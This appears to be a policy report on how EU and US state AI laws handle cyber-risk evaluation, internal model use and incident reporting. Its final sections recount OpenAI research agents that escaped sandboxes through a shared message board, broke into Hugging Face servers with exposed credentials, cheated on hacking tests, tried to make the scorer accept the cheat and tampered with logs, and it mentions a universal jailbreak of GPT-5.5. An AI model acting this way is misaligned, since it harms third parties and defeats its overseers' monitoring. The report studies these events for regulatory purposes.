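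A model can also reach a measurable threshold that is far from actual damage, as AISI's shorter tasks show. AISI estimates that six of these tasks take an expert at least eight hours, the length METR's template uses for its cyber tier. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI has few human timings for these tasks, but the model had probably reached that tier by May 2026. The result does not show whether the model could get past the staff of a defended utility or keep the water off for more than an hour.

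### Developers' system cards

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and tests based on the Firefox browser and on open-source software.

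These results are evidence about a model's skill with software flaws, which an attacker needs to get through a utility's defences. They give little information about pumps, circuit breakers or recovery times. A comparison with the company's previous model shows only that capability has risen, but a supervisor would need to know whether the increase makes a successful attack noticeably more likely.

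The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that cyber evaluations can understate real risk if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. Outsiders using better scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) have reportedly found greater cyber capabilities in some models than the developer measured before release. A developer's score is therefore better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't.

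### Uplift studies

In an uplift study of cyberattacks, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, set both the same task in a simulated network, and give only one group the model. If 20% of the people without the model succeed and 40% of those with it do, the model has doubled the success rate. This is the most direct way to test whether a model lowers the barriers for attackers "significantly", the term used in the EU Code's definition of cyber offence. Uplift studies are less relevant to the state laws, which cover only cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight.

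A convincing study needs many volunteers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 people in each group. Attacks on infrastructure are likely to succeed much less often. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take about 760 attempts in each group, and each attempt might last days.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes controlled uplift studies as the ideal source of evidence, but costly and sometimes infeasible. For example, nobody can recruit a state's best hackers for a realistic experiment against its rivals. Such studies also can't measure the effect of a model that doesn't exist yet, although the Code requires developers to plan for future capabilities.

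### Combining test scores with expert estimates

In March 2025, no cybersecurity benchmark linked particular scores to concrete threats such as helping a professional hacker compromise national infrastructure, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). The nonprofit SaferAI has since tried to supply this link. Murray and colleagues, most of whose lead researchers work there, built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which estimates the yearly damage from one type of attack:

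expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Some researchers estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics, and multiplying the chances of success at each step. They first use past incidents, threat reports and expert review to estimate all the factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a given benchmark task. An expert might judge that a model able to solve a certain hacking challenge would raise the chance of getting into a network from 10% to 15%.

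The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. The experts give a best guess and a range for each factor. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and calculates the total loss each time, which produces a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

Two of the nine models concern infrastructure. In both, a highly capable group moves from a facility's office network to its control systems to disrupt its operations, and the models differ only in whether the facility is small or large. The results suggest that more capable AI would increase the number of groups attacking large facilities relative to small ones, but that the number of successful attacks per year would rise less at large facilities than at small ones. The estimates for large facilities assumed that the best AI available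 in October 2025 could not yet meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits. An AI model that could solve every benchmark task could probably provide that help.

The evidence behind these two results is weak, because no panel of human experts estimated how AI would change the factors. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted worked on only one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight models, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

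For the ransomware model, the simulated experts gave probabilities within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. If the same pattern holds for infrastructure, the results for power and water facilities may be far too low.

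In two of the nine models, neither of them about infrastructure, the risk estimated with simulated experts unexpectedly fell when attackers gained access to the best AI of the time. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to their giving narrower ranges than the baseline did. The decrease from narrower ranges came from the method, because when a small chance of enormous damage drives the average, a narrower range can cut off the high end and make the risk look smaller.

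All nine risk models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, which may overstate the risk from a closed model. Anthropic's Claude Fable, for example, blocks cybersecurity tasks or passes them to a less powerful model, according to SC Media. But safeguards can fail. AISI needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to comply with every malicious cyber request in the test, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated its safeguards. A supervisor could add the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards as another factor in the formula, as Murray and colleagues also suggest. The risk models also leave out the response of defenders, who can use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

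Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The method is useful because it lets experts see where they disagree. If one company assumes an attacker has a 2% chance of reaching the control system and another assumes 10%, a supervisor can ask both for their evidence or commission a test of that step. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using such models to define policy triggers at particular capability levels, but warns that it is still not feasible to predict the consequences for society perfectly.

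### Why an average loss does not answer the legal question

In a hypothetical example, suppose attackers target a country's water utilities 20 times a year, 1% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $500 million in damage on average. The expected annual loss is 20 × 0.01 × $500 million = $100 million. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected annual loss rises to $300 million.

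Neither figure shows whether a single incident could cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is the threshold in the US state laws. If every successful attack costs $500 million, no incident can pass the threshold, however many attacks succeed. But the average would also be $500 million if nine out of ten successful attacks cost $50 million and the tenth cost $4.55 billion. In the second case, the chance that at least one incident passes the threshold in a year would be about 2% at the lower success rate, or 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^20.

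| | 1% success | 3% success |
|---|---|---|
| Expected annual loss | $100 million | $300 million |
| Yearly chance of an incident above $1 billion if every success costs $500 million | 0% | 0% |
| Yearly chance of an incident above $1 billion if one success in ten costs $4.55 billion and the rest cost $50 million | About 2% | About 6% |

The difference between the last two rows depends on how severe an attack on the utility can be, which no test of the AI model measures. Its severity may depend, for example, on whether the utility has spare pumps or whether a town can bring in water by road. To use the state threshold, a developer would need data from utilities and their insurers as well as its own test results.

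Murray and colleagues expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters account for much of the average loss, and they consider such events hard to estimate by intuition. They suggest modelling extreme losses separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. Insurers have relevant experience because the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

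Deaths need a separate estimate because Murray and colleagues measure all harm in dollars for simplicity, although they acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure could kill people. The state definition also covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and an attack on several hospitals could exceed that number while causing much less than $1 billion in property damage.

### Open-weight models and the baseline

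The example also doesn't specify what the new model should be compared with. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards. In October 2026, the best open-weight model for cyber tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts such models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

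Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time without AI, 2.5% of the time with the best open-weight model and 3% of the time with a new closed model. The closed model adds $200 million to the expected annual loss compared with a world without AI, but only $50 million compared with a world in which attackers already have the open-weight model. Both figures are correct, and a developer that can choose the baseline will probably prefer the smaller one.

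There is a reasonable argument for using the open-weight baseline. If attackers can already download a model that is nearly as good, withholding the closed one protects few people and deprives defenders of a useful tool. But if every developer compares its model only with the others, total risk can keep rising while each company reports a small addition. Once open-weight models catch up, the closed model in the example would add nothing by this measure, even though the expected annual loss would have tripled from $100 million to $300 million.

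The baseline also wrongly treats the two kinds of access as equivalent. The developer of a closed model can monitor its customers, ban accounts and improve its safeguards. AISI points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases a model's weights. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks in an evaluation by SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

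A lag of six to seven months gives utilities some time to prepare. If that lag held for every skill, a skill that first appeared in a closed model in April 2026 would be available in a downloadable model around October or November. But the lag is uncertain. In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It cautioned that this estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so their estimates do not show that the lag grew between July and October. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but that it was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

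Defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests. In a report from late October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Utilities can be particularly slow to install updates because they may have to stop machinery to do so.

A supervisor could avoid much of the argument by requiring the developer to compare its model both with no AI and with the best open-weight model on a stated date. The first comparison would show how much danger AI has created overall, and the second would show how much of it restricting the developer's model could still prevent. The developer would have to repeat the second comparison whenever a stronger open-weight model appeared.

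### Reports from infrastructure operators

Real attacks would be the best check on all these estimates, but AI developers and infrastructure operators usually report evidence about them to different authorities. Developers report to bodies such as the AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services, while a water utility reports a cyberattack under cybersecurity law.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The early warning must indicate whether the operator suspects a malicious act, and the final report must describe the type of threat or the likely root cause. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for reports to the Cybersecurity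 and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours. These reports cover matters such as the vulnerabilities the attackers exploited and the techniques they used.

Neither law lists AI involvement among the required contents of a report. An operator could mention it when describing the cause or the attackers' techniques, and authorities could add a question to their own forms. Without a standard question, though, a supervisor can't count AI-enabled attacks, because when a report doesn't mention AI, the attackers may not have used it, the operator may not have known, or nobody may have checked.

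Even with a standard question, operators would often have to guess. A utility can see that someone entered its network and what they changed, but not whether the attacker wrote the code alone or with a model's help. Speed is weak evidence of AI use, since experienced attackers also automate their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow confident attribution to AI, because other factors could explain the same trends.

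A yes-or-no answer could mislead even if the operator knew all the facts. Suppose a security company uses an AI model to find a flaw in hospital software, and a hospital hurries to install the fix, which takes its booking system down for a day. AI contributed to the failure, but nobody attacked the hospital.

For this case, a form with separate questions on whether AI took part in an attack, whether it contributed to a failure in some other way, and what evidence supports each answer would work better than one with only the question "Was AI involved?" It would also let the operator answer "unknown". With the single question, a "yes" would group a side effect of defensive work with AI-enabled attacks, and a "no" would hide a real way that AI can disrupt a service.

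Developers hold some of the missing evidence. If an attacker used a closed model, the developer's logs may contain requests that match the tools or targets in the utility's report. The cybersecurity authority would have to send the relevant technical details to the AI supervisor, and the supervisor would have to forward them to the developer, before the developer deleted its logs. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer would have logs to search.

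## Monitoring a model during development, internal use and release

Developers also have to decide when to measure their indicators. A developer that tested its model's hacking skill only at release would miss what the model could do months earlier, when engineers inside the company were already using it, and any changes after release. The EU Code covers all these periods but leaves much of the timing to the developer. The state laws require regular reports on internal use but no monitoring of customers' use after release.

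### What the Code requires

Three measures in the Code deal with timing. Measure 1.2 covers a model's whole life, Measure 3.5 covers the period after release, and Measure 7.6 covers updates to the Model Report, in which a developer explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable. Companies that sign the Code commit to everything in the middle column of this table.

| Measure | What a signatory must do | Examples and choices left to the developer |
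|---|---|---|
| 1.2: whole lifecycle | Run light evaluations at appropriate trigger points, and assess more deeply if the results call for it | Triggers based on time, training compute, development stage, user access, compute used while answering, or affordances |
| 3.5: monitoring after release | Gather information on whether each risk is still acceptable, consider the listed methods, and monitor the model inside the developer's own products | All 11 methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, searches of known malware and public forums, and privacy-preserving logs |
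| 3.5: external evaluators | Give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, publish selection criteria, and not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules | The number of evaluators, the criteria and the form of access |
| 7.6: Model Report updates | Update the report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its argument, and at least every six months for the most capable models | Five grounds for an update, such as new tools, changed uses or near misses |

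The developer must describe and justify its trigger points in its framework, and its choice affects what the tests can detect. Suppose training lasts 120 days and uses the same amount of compute each day. A developer that tests on day 12 and then whenever total compute has doubled will test again on days 24, 48 and 96. This spacing is defensible because each doubling tends to bring a roughly similar gain in capability, but it leaves no test between days 48 and 96. Monthly tests would shorten that gap. Neither schedule would detect improvements from better tools that engineers gave the model after training, so the developer would also need a trigger based on affordances.

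A signatory must take the 11 monitoring methods into account but does not have to use any particular one. User feedback is of little use for detecting cyberattacks, because attackers have no reason to report them to the developer. Logs and searches of known malware are more promising. For loss of control, the most relevant method is monitoring things that outsiders cannot see, such as a model's hidden chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). A developer that relied on a feedback form and a public leaderboard could call its monitoring "appropriate", and the AI Office would have to explain why it was not.

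Samwald and colleagues require developers to give external evaluators access to the most capable version of a model on the market, its chain of thought if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with access only to the public version might measure its filters instead of the model's abilities. The developer may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for at most 30 business days. But the developer writes the criteria for selecting evaluators, and it need not provide this access if it considers the model at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

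Most Model Report updates are due within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code does not define. But when a developer deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before it releases the change.

### Internal-use summaries in the states

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule in writing.

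The three states differ on who controls this schedule. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, the new office must agree to any schedule other than the quarterly one. In Illinois, the reference to the agency's agreement comes at the end of a clause about written updates, so it is unclear whether the agency must approve the schedule itself.

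None of the three laws lists what a summary must contain, so a page of general reassurance would count as one, as would a detailed account of which agents can change the company's training code. New York's office could narrow this range because it can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

The word "any" also means that a company that has made no assessment may have nothing to summarise. The duty to publish a framework partly fills this gap. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight, and the company must then follow it. However, under the act as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the duty to send summaries starts a year before the duty to have a framework.

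### One model under both regimes

Suppose a large US developer with engineers in San Francisco and New York has signed the Code and plans a model called Heron. The company uses the quarterly schedule for its state summaries. Assume the Code and the laws stay as they are.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office receives | What the states receive | What supervisors do not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
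| 11 January 2027 | The company calculates that training will exceed the EU and state compute thresholds | A notification by 25 January and access to the framework by 1 March | Nothing new, since the framework is already public | Most of the technical plans |
| 3 May 2027 | In a light test during training, Heron gets through a simulated utility network in 5% of attempts | Nothing automatically | Nothing | The test result |
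| 7 June 2027 | Engineers start using Heron to write the company's code | Nothing automatically | Nothing yet | The agents' permissions |
| 30 June and 30 September 2027 | The company summarises its assessments of internal use | Nothing automatically | Two confidential summaries | The full assessments and the logs |
| 4 October 2027 | The company releases Heron in the EU and the US | The Model Report | A public report with a summary of the risk assessments | Most individual test runs |
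| 7 February 2028 | The company lets Heron operate customers' industrial software | An updated Model Report by 11 February, if the company finishes it on 4 February | A new public report only if the company considers this a substantial modification | How each customer sets up the connection |
| 7 August 2028 | The six-month update is due, but the company will release a more capable model on 28 August | Nothing, because the Code waives the update | No report on customers' use | New patterns of use among Heron's customers |
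| 4 October 2028 | The company's yearly review of its framework is due | Any update to the framework | Any material change to the framework, published within 30 days | The detailed evidence behind the review |

The company uses Heron internally for 17 weeks before the AI Office receives a routine report on that use. The Model Report must then describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The state supervisors learn about internal use earlier, but the summaries they receive might omit the 5% result from May, because the danger it indicates comes mainly from outside attackers.

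After release, the AI Office receives much more than the states do. The Model Report must include the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. Five samples can easily miss a rare behaviour. If Heron still succeeded in 5% of attempts on the utility network, there would be a 77% chance (0.95^5) that all five samples were failures. The developer must also include any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the Office can ask for a larger sample.

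The Office may also receive a report shortly after a release, too late to comment before customers are affected. In February 2028, the company must finish its updated report before it releases the industrial feature, but it has five business days to give the Office access to it. For the original release, the Office can allow the report to be delayed by up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report.

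The August exception makes sense for the company because it avoids a long report on a model the company was about to surpass. But customers might keep using Heron in factories for years. Once Heron is no longer among the company's most capable models, the six-month updates stop, and the Office depends on the company to notice if something undermines its earlier argument.

### Does the AI Act cover unreleased models?

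It is unclear whether the AI Act would let the Office demand information about Heron's internal use between June and October. The Act attaches most duties to placing a model on the market, which Article 3(9) defines as first making it available on the EU market. Recital 97 also states that the duties for general-purpose models start at that point, but recitals help courts interpret a law and do not create duties.

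On a narrow reading, no systemic-risk duties under the Act apply to Heron until October, and none would ever apply to a model the company never released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Under Article 3(63), the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market (quoted in a Commission consultation paper hosted by the think tank Open Future, 2025). Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

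On a broad reading, the duties begin much earlier. Under Article 55(1)(b), the systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate include those arising from a model's development, as well as those arising from its release or use. It would be odd if a duty to manage development risks began only after most development was over. The European Commission accepts in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some duties, such as notifying it about a model, relate to the development stage. Its later guidelines, as quoted by PPC Land, date the start of a model's lifecycle to "the start of the large pre-training run". Recital 97 makes an exception for internal processes, but then states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

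Internal use might count as placing a model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples of placing on the market include using a model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. If Heron screened requests to the company's public chatbot from June, the company might have placed Heron on the market four months before its official release.

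Apollo Research finds several ways the Act could cover internal use but calls the question open. One possible way is through its coverage of AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. That would do little to bring internal use of Heron under the Act, because Heron's engineers are in San Francisco and New York.

The Code calls for risk management "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and its rules on whether to proceed apply to development and use as well as sale. But its glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a signatory could argue that the Code excludes any model that the Act excludes.

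For a model like Heron, the broad reading is more convincing, because the company intends to sell it and must notify the Commission before training ends. The narrow reading is stronger for an experimental model that only researchers use. The hardest case is a model that a company never sells but uses to write code for products it does sell. The answer would depend on whether that work is "essential" to the products, and the Act does not define "essential". Lawyers had to consider the market-placement rule after OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026.

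The state laws largely avoid this problem because they cover developers that have begun training a frontier model and explicitly mention internal use. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Heron qualifies in June because some of the engineers work there, but if they had all been in San Francisco, New York might not have been able to require a summary until October.

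### The case for supervising internal use

A company's staff can usually use its most capable model before anyone else. They may use it with fewer safeguards than customers would have, and agents running on it may be able to change the company's code, training data and tests. If Heron weakened a safety test in July, the company might rely on that test in its October Model Report. Supervision that started at release would be too late to prevent this, and the evidence the supervisor received might already be unreliable.

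This argument is stronger for loss of control than for cyber offence. Outside criminals generally can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it, but an AI agent running inside the company may already have the access it would need to escape supervision.

The main objections are cost, secrecy and a perverse incentive. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. A company that produced a new internal version every week and fully evaluated each one would always have about four evaluations under way. It would also have to tell a public agency what its unreleased models could do, which would make the agency an attractive target for spies. To reduce this risk, the California legislature exempted the summaries from public-records requests and restricted access to them within the agency.

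The most serious objection to reporting duties is that they could discourage safety work. If every written assessment creates something to report, a cautious lawyer might advise the company to write fewer of them. A company that looked hard for problems would also have more to report to the supervisor than one that barely looked.

These objections count against a full assessment of every internal version, but they are weaker against a short factual report. A supervisor could ask which unreleased models a company uses, what it uses them for, how many agents can change safety-critical systems, and how often monitoring has failed. A company could answer most of these questions from its own records, even if it had not written a risk assessment. The Code's light evaluations also show that a developer can check versions frequently without repeating the full process. A confidential report would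 still be a security risk, but it would not need to include the results of dangerous tests.

### Open-weight models

Monitoring after release is hardest for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see what people do with private copies. Suppose Heron's developer had published the model's weights and also offered it on its own website. In one month, the website handles 1 million tasks, and the company identifies 20 attempts to attack industrial systems. If private users run another 9 million tasks, the same rate would mean 180 more attempts. But the true number could be much higher, because attackers may choose private copies to avoid the company's logs.

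The Code has no separate monitoring scheme for open-weight models. Some of its example methods still work, such as searching public code and malware, rewarding people who report flaws, and supporting academic research. Logging works only for the service the developer runs itself. External testing becomes easier because, under the Code, developers can give evaluators access by publishing the weights, and other researchers can then test the model without asking permission. The public may therefore know more about an open-weight model's abilities than about a closed model's, but less about how people use it.

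If the developer later discovered a serious problem, it could stop offering downloads and inform the AI Office by updating its Model Report. But it could not recall the copies people had already downloaded, so neither it nor the AI Office could remove the danger.

The assessment before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model. The Code requires safeguards to be robust enough for how the developer distributes the model, including against fine-tuning attacks, which retrain a model to remove its refusals. One of its suggestions is to keep the weights private at first. The developer could run the model as an online service for six months, study how people misuse it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This would delay useful work, for example by a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company. It would also provide little evidence about attackers who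 waited to download the weights.

California's law treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so a large developer must publish its risk summary by the time it releases the weights. After that, the developer has no duty to find out what others do with the weights, and its internal-use summaries cover only its own use. A supervisor that wanted to know more could ask the websites that host open-weight models for download figures and lists of modified versions. Because a single download could serve thousands of users or none, these would give only a rough idea of how far a model had spread.

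## Deciding which incidents must be reported

Model Reports and quarterly summaries follow a schedule, so a supervisor that relied on them could wait months to learn that an agent had broken into a hospital's network. The laws therefore require separate reports of the worst events within days or hours. Most legal definitions of these events depend on harm, such as a death or the failure of an essential service. In 2026, AI agents got into other organisations' systems several times without causing such harm, and lawyers disagreed about whether the developers had to tell anyone.

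### The EU's serious incidents

Under Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, a developer whose model poses systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay" and describe possible corrective measures. The definition is in Article 3(49), which the Commission began to interpret in draft guidance described in DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025). A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four harms:

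- a death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not quantify "serious", and its infrastructure clause covers only disruptions that are also irreversible. If an AI agent caused a blackout like Ukraine's in 2015, which crews ended within hours, it might not fall under that clause, but it could still count as a reportable incident if somebody died or expensive equipment burned out.

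The words "directly or indirectly" widen the definition. The Commission's draft guidance accepts an indirect causal link, but it covers high-risk AI systems such as hiring tools. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the guidance does not address the separate duty on developers of general-purpose models. If a chatbot gave a technician wrong instructions and the technician then wrecked a pump, the chatbot's developer could only reason by analogy from this guidance when deciding whether to report the incident.

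Commitment 9 of the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not mention. These include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself. But the Act's definitions take priority, so a company could argue that a breach counts only if it also causes one of the four harms. That reading would make the Code's separate deadline for breaches nearly redundant. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Commission has said in guidance that breaches count, but the guidance is not binding.

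### The states' critical safety incidents

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
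- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only deception can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until it led to an injury. An escaped agent that did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone would also fall outside the first three kinds of incident, because the damage would be below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. If the same escape also caused a single injury, such as a broken arm, it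 would be reportable.

### Deadlines and contents

| Law or code | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |
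| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California, and Illinois from January 2027 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

Under the Code, developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack that injures nobody. The drafters may have reasoned that a warning can still stop an attack from spreading. The deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, and its 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the emergency, such as the police. Illinois sets the same 24-hour limit, according to the Illinois Senate GOP.

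A developer's first report to the EU must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer must send a final report that adds an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from monitoring. Samwald and colleagues also require developers to keep the records for at least five years, because evidence about a model's behaviour is often scattered and easily overwritten.

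The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow the Code's list, but the law firm act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that no field shows whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

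California's form requires much less. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but does not have to. It could truthfully complete the form in one paragraph without mentioning that its staff had seen warning signs weeks before.

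### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The breach that tested these definitions started inside OpenAI, which in spring 2026 was training research models it did not intend to release. It ran their agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), often without internet access or any way to contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent left a note in an internal service that supplied software to the sandboxes, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents began to use the service as a message board, and two weeks later one of them reached the internet through it.

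An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through the company's network, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents' heavy use crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board, and resumed testing. The people who handled the crash did not know what the board was or why it mattered. By 8 July the agents had created a new one and were back on the internet.

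OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and agents stuck on these began to look for answers elsewhere. They guessed that Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, might have them. On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and by the next day the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized".

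The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an article on the technology news site TNW. This did not improve their test scores. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had found the answers.

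Hugging Face detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach on 16 July. Meanwhile the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. The next day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed the connection on 21 July.

OpenAI then let outsiders examine what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at the company's offices and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Greenblatt writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task.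 They then spent days working together to try to make the scorer accept it, including by trying to tamper with logs.

### Was the breach reportable?

| Condition | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Act: death or serious harm to health | Nobody was hurt | No |
| EU Act: irreversible infrastructure disruption | No essential service failed | No |
| EU Act: breach of fundamental-rights law | Agents obtained limited private data | Possibly, if it included personal data |
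| EU Act: serious harm to property | Agents copied credentials and private code | Arguable |
| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Agents ran code on 41 production servers | Yes |
| States: theft of weights, or loss of control, with injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| States: harm from a catastrophic risk | Far fewer than 50 casualties and no sign of $1 billion in damage | No |
| States: deception to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents evaded security checks and tried to tamper with logs | Probably |
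| States: outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The test measured hacking skill in a closed environment | Probably |
| States: materially increased catastrophic risk | A complex attack that no person ordered, with limited damage | Unclear |

Only California's law was in force in July. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, but Arnold and Llerena argue that the company may not have had to send one. The answer depends on whether the agents were deceptive, and a developer has to report deception only if it meets all of the law's conditions at once. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The agents may have been searching for answers by any available means without trying to deceive anyone.

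The August investigation makes that reading harder to defend. TNW reports that it found agents evading automated security checks at both companies, though the agents made less effort to avoid humans. Tampering with a log is meant to mislead whoever reads it. A lawyer could still object that the deception was aimed mainly at the scorer, and that a scorer is not one of the developer's "controls".

The catastrophic-risk condition is the most doubtful. It refers to an increase in risk without specifying a baseline or a size. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", and agents that can cooperate for days on an attack nobody ordered do seem more likely to cause a disaster than agents that can't. Arnold and Llerena reply that nearly every capability gain adds some risk, and that this event was far from causing mass injury. Developers also have an incentive not to report, since reporting the incident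 amounts to telling the state that their model has made a catastrophe more likely.

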